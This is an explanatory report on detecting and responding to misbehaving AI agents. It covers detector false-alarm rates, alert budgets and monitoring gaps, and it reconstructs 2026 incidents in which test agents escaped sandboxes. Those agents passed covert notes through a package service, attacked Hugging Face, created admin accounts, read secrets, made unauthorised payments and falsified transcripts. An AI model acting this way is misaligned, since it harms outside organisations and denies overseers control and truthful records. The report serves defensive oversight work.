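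The same problem affects detectors of other faults. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied "silent failures", in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without an error message. In one set of 165 airline and retail runs, their detector caught 63% of failures with its threshold set to flag 10% of good runs. Its precision was 0.978, but 87% of those runs had failed. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

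### Tools that the detector has never seen

A company changes its agents' tools more often than it retrains a detector. Abbasi and colleagues measure the effect of these changes with *tool coverage*, the share of tool calls in a test whose tool also appeared in the training data. If the invoice agent's ledger got a new connector with new tool names, about 60 of the agent's 100 calls an evening would use tools missing from the training data, and coverage would fall from 100% to about 40%.

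To isolate this effect, the team hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test traces and changed nothing else. The behaviour detector ignores tool names, so its AUROC stayed the same.

| Tool coverage | Behaviour | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 78% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 23% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

When about half the tools are unknown, the tool counts no longer help, and when more are unknown, they make the detector worse than one without them. The sequence detector's score fell from 0.936 to 0.674, moving it from first to last of the three. A company that chose its detector by scores measured with all tools known could therefore end up with the worst of the three after a large change of tools.

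False alerts increased even more. With no known tools, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657, or about 644 false alerts per 1,000 sessions at 2% prevalence. The sequence detector's rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737.

The main cause is that the detectors received inputs that never occurred in training. When a session uses only tools that were absent from the combined detector's training data, every tool count is zero. The detector compares each count with the training average before scoring, so it treats a zero as unusually low use of that tool, which changes the score. In training sessions, low counts for some tools came with higher counts for others. When every count is zero, the changes add up to the same amount for every such session.

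The team measured this amount in a related test, training the detector on four of AgentDrift's five domains and testing it on the fifth. The increase multiplied the detector's estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. Because it is the same for every session in the new domain, it doesn't change their ranking, but it pushes many good sessions over the threshold. The ranking gets worse because only the behavioural features still distinguish one session from another, and training had set their weights to work together with the tool counts.

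The sequence detector represents any unfamiliar tool with a special code. No training session contained an unfamiliar tool, so training never adjusted the network's response to that code, and that response strongly favoured "attack".

Dropout largely fixes this. During training, the team randomly replaced one in five tool names with the code for an unknown tool, so the sequence detector learned to use other evidence when a name was missing. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 however many names the team hid. Its AUROC was 0.943 when all tools were known, slightly higher than without dropout. When no tools were known, it was 0.794, up from 0.674 without dropout but still below the behaviour detector's 0.830.

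Dropout can't prevent every threshold failure. The rebuilt DriftNet uses embeddings of tool names, so a new name doesn't create an untrained input. When the team tested it on domains left out of training, it still ranked sessions well, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959. But the scores had shifted, so with the old threshold, the false-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.106 in the web domain and recall fell to 0.345 in banking.

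Holding out the invented people and companies, or whole tasks, left the tools unchanged and made no clear difference to how well the detectors ranked sessions. This suggests that a new supplier is less of a concern for the invoice agent's detector than a new ledger connector. The tool results need some caution, though, because AgentDrift's five domains share no tools, which makes a new domain an extreme case. In a similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs, tool counts did not consistently make the combined detector worse than the behaviour detector.

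### Moving to a different setting

The hardest test was to train detectors on AgentDrift and use them on AgentDojo. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and the tasks, attacks and language models also differ. All the trained detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless traces and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

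The same kinds of detector could do the detection task when the team trained them on AgentDojo. They scored between 0.74 and 0.996 on different user tasks from the same benchmark. The rebuilt DriftNet scored 0.956 in this test, compared with 0.481 after training on AgentDrift.

But part of that success comes from another shortcut. Five fixed phrases from AgentDojo's attacks appear in 99.6% of its hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones. They also appear in 95% of the failed attacks, so they are a sign of an attack whether or not the agent obeyed it. A company's attackers may not use those phrases.

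AlignmentCheck did transfer to AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Sonnet. It checks whether each action serves the user's request, which applies to any set of tools. That may explain the result, although the study can't prove it. Meta had also tested the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark.

Even so, a good ranking did not guarantee useful alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of the hijacked traces and 17.3% of the harmless ones, which implies a precision of 0.096 if 2% of traces are hijacked. With Sonnet, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, which implies a precision of 0.320 at the same prevalence. The Sonnet figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59) because there were so few harmless traces. On AgentDrift, Sonnet's precision was only 0.054, lower than Llama's.

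Chennabasappa and colleagues reported a recall of about 83% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% for AlignmentCheck. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be about 0.40. These results are not directly comparable with those of Abbasi and colleagues, who used a different model as the judge and left out the agent's reasoning. But false-positive rates for the same basic method ranged from 2.5% to 31%, which is a strong reason not to rely on a developer's figure.

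Longer sessions could be more prone to false alarms, because one wrongly flagged step flags the whole session. If AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged 1% of the invoice agent's harmless calls, each independently, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alert in an ordinary evening of 100 calls.

A detector can fail even when the agent hasn't changed. Naagarajan and Streif tested customer-service agents with customers simulated by a language model. One detector compared the agent's text with text from successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the simulated customer. A detector based on the agent model's internal activity stayed at about 0.8, but a company can use it only with access to the model's internals. The invoice agent's detector might have a similar problem if suppliers started writing their emails with a different AI model.

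The results from Abbasi and colleagues are a reason to be wary of untested detectors, but they can't be used to predict how well a detector would work at any particular company. AgentDrift's traces are synthetic, and 81% of AgentDojo's hijacked traces come from a single model, GPT-4o. The team tested their own reconstructions of the trained detectors, so the original DriftNet might do better. They also scored sessions only after they had finished, so recall measures the share of attacks detected, not the share prevented. None of the attackers tried to avoid detection, and features that an attacker can influence are unreliable in live use.

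### Testing a detector on local sessions

A company should test a detector on its own agents' sessions before anyone acts on its alerts. It needs good sessions that the detector was not trained on, including awkward ones such as a genuine request from an auditor. It also needs bad sessions, which it can produce by planting harmless test attacks in the mailbox of a test copy of the agent.

A small sample gives little information about rare errors. If a detector raises no alerts on the 30 evenings used for the Leeds agent's baseline, the company can be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 good sessions without an alert. The three live invoice agents would take 100 evenings to produce that many, and the result would be a combined rate that might not hold for each office.

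The company must also decide how to count attacks that the agent resisted. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck flagged 21% of failed attacks with Llama and 6% with Sonnet. A team that wants to know who is sending planted instructions may welcome those alerts, but a team looking only for hijacked agents would count them as false alarms.

### An alert budget

The next step is to decide how many alerts the staff can investigate properly. Suppose the company runs 1,000 agent sessions a week and its analysts can read 30 flagged traces in that time. Reviewing the combined detector's 203 alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 51 hours. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about ten false alerts and leave the analysts time for 20 true ones.

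The company can set that threshold without examples of attacks by finding the score that only 1% of known good sessions exceed. Naagarajan and Streif set their thresholds this way, using runs known to have succeeded. Reducing the false-positive rate from 20% to 5% lowered their detector's recall from 0.708 to 0.576. That loss of recall seems worthwhile to avoid four times as many false alerts, though a company with few sessions and a lot to lose might prefer the higher recall.

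Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for review. The analysts could read the 30 highest-scoring traces each week. This keeps the workload steady even if all the scores shift, but in a week with many attacks the analysts would have to continue down the list. Breaches of written limits should not count towards those 30. If the invoice agent tries to make a payment, someone should review the trace that day, whatever its score.

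Exceeding the budget wastes time and can also make operators distrust the system. Axelsson argued that if even half the alarms were false, most operators would lose faith in the system and treat every alarm with extreme scepticism. He based this on research in places such as power stations and paper mills, because no one had yet done experiments on intrusion alarms.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more recent study by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

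The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. An approval request also differs from a security alert, which suggests that something is wrong. Anthropic also used the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people stop paying attention after many harmless requests.

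### A second check before calling a person

An automatic second check can remove many false alerts before they reach anyone. Claude Code uses one, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A language model first gives a quick yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step.

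Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. However, in 52 real cases of overeager agent behaviour, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

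Suppose 10 out of 10,000 calls are dangerous. The quick check alone would correctly block about nine calls and wrongly block 849. With the second check, the system would correctly block about eight and wrongly block 40. The share of blocked calls that were dangerous would rise from about 1% to 17%, but the system would miss roughly one more dangerous call. Most blocked calls don't involve a person, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

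A company could do something similar with finished sessions by having a language model read each flagged trace before an analyst does. If this second check removed the same proportions of false and true alerts as Anthropic's did, the combined detector's 188 false alerts would fall to about nine and its 15 true ones to about 14. This is probably too optimistic, because Anthropic tested single actions by coding agents, and a harmless session that closely resembles an attack may be flagged by both checks. The company would need to measure the whole process, including the second check, in its local tests.

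### Resetting thresholds after a change

A threshold that works now may be wrong a few months later. When the inventory shows that an agent has a new tool, the company should calculate tool coverage, run the standard set of old invoices and planted attacks through the test copy, and set the threshold again. If a known tool has only changed its name, mapping the new name to the old one restores coverage without retraining. If the tool does something new, the detector probably needs new training examples.

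Other changes can make the reference data out of date. Naagarajan and Streif changed their airline agent's randomness setting and found that the detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Rebuilding the reference from new successful runs raised it to 0.814. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but rebuilding takes little work when the company already knows which recent sessions were successful.

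Adjusting the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal is not enough, because the detector may still miss most attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on domains left out of training, using 200 unlabelled traces to restore the detectors' usual alert rate. The combined detector's average false-positive rate fell to between 0.22 and 0.31, but at 2% prevalence the sequence detector's recall dropped to between 0.12 and 0.27. An analyst watching only the number of alerts would not have noticed that the detector was missing about three-quarters or more of the attacks, but planted test attacks would have revealed it.

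## How the incidents of 2026 were noticed and stopped

Benchmarks and planted attacks can show whether a detector raises an alert, but not how people respond to it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents they were running, mostly in training or tests, went beyond what they were sanctioned to do. The useful questions about each incident are whether the owner knew about the agent, what signal existed, who noticed it and how soon, and what stopped the agent.

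The best-documented case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of how OpenAI noticed the problem comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

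### Warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but they all shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and some used it to leave notes for one another. Agents in training runs had started doing this two months earlier.

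| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package service, the first known case | No known response |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there, asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the notes and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response do not grasp the significance of the notes |
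| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a scan of the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the crash of the package service | Staff take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new set of notes | No known response until 19 July |

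The alert of 27 June was correct, and the responders found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. Scanning a network is normal for an agent in a hacking test, so the staff may have seen the activity as ordinary work aimed at the wrong target. A written limit on targets would have made the decision easier, because any attempt to reach a system outside the exercise would have violated that limit.

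The agents triggered the alert on 5 July only because they had used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Responders then found an administrator account that agents had created nine days earlier. They saved the service's storage before rebuilding it, removed the credential that many agents had shared, and reported a flaw to the software's developer. These steps were sensible for a compromised server but did not address the agents' behaviour. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

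The rebuild had restored the server, but not the model, to a known state. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents could exchange notes and reach the internet.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and says in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

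### Nine days from breach to attribution

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

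The attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. METR reports that activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended then.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that it said was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

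OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face through an alert about separate activity. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to an identity system. Agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to discover its role in the attack.

Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored keys, passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

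On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside hosting service. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks. It also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's account, an internal alert started the investigation, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection. In both accounts, Hugging Face's public notice came first. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

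OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the model. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version that was receiving little traffic. An inventory of every deployment of each model would probably have made that search much quicker.

### OpenAI's estimate of what better monitoring would have done

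Before the attack, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or tests. For the more capable Astra models, the requirement also covers ordinary internal use with tools.

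OpenAI says if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with this estimate, and METR did not check it. Before reviewing old runs, OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour. If the estimate relies on those improvements, it shows how well the monitor detects an attack its developers have already studied.

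An extra day's warning might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI received a correct alert two weeks before the breach and let the agents continue. Chain-of-thought monitoring may also become less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

The gap in coverage is better evidence for more monitoring than the estimate is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of earlier cases, found none in which an agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all the listed cases if companies applied it. An inventory could help by recording which monitor covers each agent, so that someone would notice an unmonitored test before it started.

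Outside researchers may eventually be able to check such claims. In November, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI would give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to internal models and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

### Incidents found months later

OpenAI reviewed old runs and found more cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the company's disclosure page by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

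On 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found in public. It had questioned in its chain of thought whether it had permission. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later. Also in June, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, after questioning in writing whether its actions were ethical. An automated grader checked the agent's work but did not consistently flag the behaviour, and marked some of the responses correct.

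An OpenAI agent also accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the US government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* covered a wider disclosure later that month.

Outside researchers brought another case to public attention. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, they documented activity by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. The agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, beginning in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but had not disclosed it because the company considered it similar to cases it had already shared.

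The table applies the four questions to the main OpenAI cases.

| Case | Known to its owner? | Signal | Who noticed, and when | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Yes, as test agents | Notes from May, alert on 27 June | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Many runs ended, for unknown reasons |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure, 19 July | Yes, as test agents | Unusual calls to an identity system | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day | Staff began stopping the tests after 5.5 hours |
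| Medicare portal, 18 June | Yes | Unclear | OpenAI, in August | Nothing at the time |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | Yes, as a test agent | Doubts in the chain of thought | OpenAI, in September | Nothing at the time |
| DseWiki, from mid-May | Yes | Thousands of public edits | OpenAI, weeks before the case became public in September | Unclear |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | Yes, in a training run | Contact with the chatbot | OpenAI, reportedly within minutes | Human reviewers, two hours later |

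Other developers took months to make their cases public. In July, Anthropic disclosed breaches that dated back to April, and in September, Google confirmed a case from May. These gaps are only an upper limit on detection time, because a company can know about an incident for weeks before disclosing it, as OpenAI did with DseWiki.

Detection may have become faster since the summer. OpenAI reportedly noticed the September case within minutes. On 6 October, a model that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, and the incident was on the disclosure page within ten days. But the comparison favours recent months, because a list published in October would omit any September incident that takes three months to find.

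The public list is also incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. But an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company's investigation had been extensive and transparent, and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. Without details of the remaining cases, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a typical detection time.

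### Known agents and unknown intruders

OpenAI was running these agents itself, so a list of agents alone would not have exposed them. METR reports that the ExploitGym tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Checking the list against the agents running would have shown approved agents carrying out a test.

Comparing accounts with a list of approved accounts would have been more useful. The administrator account that responders found on 5 July had no human sponsor, and a daily comparison could have exposed it by 27 June, when the first alert arrived. On 20 July, responders removed 22 more administrator accounts that agents had created. Giving each agent its own key would also have helped, since many agents shared one credential for the package service.

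A specified baseline could have given an even earlier warning. The agents needed the package service only to fetch software, so a rule that flagged any other use might have raised an alert on 20 April, 82 days before the breach. According to METR, leaving notes in July required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so a check of permissions alone would have found nothing wrong. A baseline learned in June might also have missed the notes, because by then agents had been leaving them for weeks.

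Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was behind the intrusion, but it did not publicly identify the operator. The agents logged in with other people's exposed credentials, so account names would have identified the wrong people. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence was a clue, but the two companies established the connection only when they compared findings. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, also could not tell who was responsible for the agent that attacked him.

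Attribution would be easier in some cases if agents identified their operator to every service they contacted, but a rogue agent using someone else's login would probably not identify itself. The operator's own network logs are a better source of evidence. When a company discloses an attack by unknown agents, any developer that tests agents can search its logs of outgoing traffic for that company's addresses, and should do so even if it believes its agents have no internet access.

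Many victims may learn who was responsible only when the operator tells them. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

### A duty to pause

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

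The second rule is probably the more important change. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let the run continue without showing it was safe. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it, because their investigation had confirmed the alert was real.

The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. If OpenAI had paged someone at 12:03 and paused the tests half an hour later, the agents would have stopped more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets.

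The pause still depends on people, though in August OpenAI was working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. In the September case in the table, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically and it continued for two more hours. The allegation is unproven, but if it is right, slow detection was no longer the main cause of delay.

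### After an alert at an ordinary company

A company with a few office agents can follow a simpler version of this procedure. Suppose an overnight detector flags the session in which the Leeds invoice agent emailed the supplier list to an outside address. The company could respond in this order:

1. **Narrow the agent's permissions.** The gateway automatically blocks the agent from sending or changing anything, but still lets it read invoices. This takes effect before anyone sees the alert.
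2. **Triage the alert.** Someone reads the flagged steps and compares them with the agent's sanctioned behaviour. The email broke a written limit, so the reviewer can confirm a real incident straight away.
3. **Preserve the traces.** The company copies the session log, the agent's notes, the planted message and the mail server's own records before anyone repairs the agent.
4. **Revoke keys.** The company cancels the agent's certificate and tokens, as well as any other credentials that the agent could read.
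5. **Pause related agents.** The inventory shows that Cork uses the same configuration and Lyon a translated one. Both stop until someone has searched their mailboxes for the same message.
6. **Return to a known version.** The company restores the last approved prompt, model and tools, clears the agent's notes and quarantines the message.
7. **Correct the records.** The company removes the unnecessary right to send mail from the inventory entry and excludes the session from future baselines.

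The company also has to warn its suppliers, since none of these steps can recover the list.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, it is wise to keep a copy from a system the agent cannot write to, such as the mail server.

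Revoking only keys known to be compromised may leave an intruder with others. Agents took a signing key from OpenAI's package service on 13 July, and it still worked on 19 July, when OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft. The safest approach for the invoice agent is to replace every credential it can reach, even those with no sign of misuse.

The sixth step is easy to leave incomplete. If the company restored the prompt but left the planted message in the mailbox, the agent might read it and send the list again. OpenAI's rebuild in July was similarly incomplete because it left the model unchanged. OpenAI later stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it.

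### The cost of stopping an agent wrongly

A duty to pause will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation. It warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. The monitor also works asynchronously, so a harmful action may be complete before the conversation stops. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

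Whether to pause before a review depends on the costs of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an alert is correct, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing an innocent agent. A pause is worthwhile on average if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of a mistake:

pH > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + H)

Suppose pausing the invoice agent by mistake costs £30 in staff time, and a timely pause would prevent £6,000 of harm. The company should then pause the agent whenever the chance of a real incident is above about 0.5%. An alert with a 7.6% chance of being correct would justify pausing the agent until someone had read the trace, but not shutting it down permanently. For an agent that schedules a supermarket chain's deliveries, a mistaken pause might cost £20,000. With the same potential harm, the threshold would be about 77%, and it would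 make more sense to block only the suspicious action.

The formula leaves out some harms, such as frequent false alarms making people less attentive. A pause can also do harm if it interrupts a task halfway. Pausing an agent that has updated 120 of 200 supplier records may leave the accounts inconsistent, so the gateway should let the agent finish the current change and block the next one.

Stopping an AI developer's agents is more expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the final stage of training for models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reported significant costs and delays to its research. These pauses were precautions after a real incident, but a false alarm about a large training run could cause similar delays for no benefit. Pausing a safety test also delays findings about what a new model can do.

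Companies can reduce the disruption from mistaken pauses by making pauses short and easy to reverse. A company should save an agent's state when it pauses, name someone who can approve a restart, and record how often pauses turn out to be mistaken. For example, if most mistaken pauses of the invoice agent happen at month-end, the company can have someone available that evening to review alerts within minutes.
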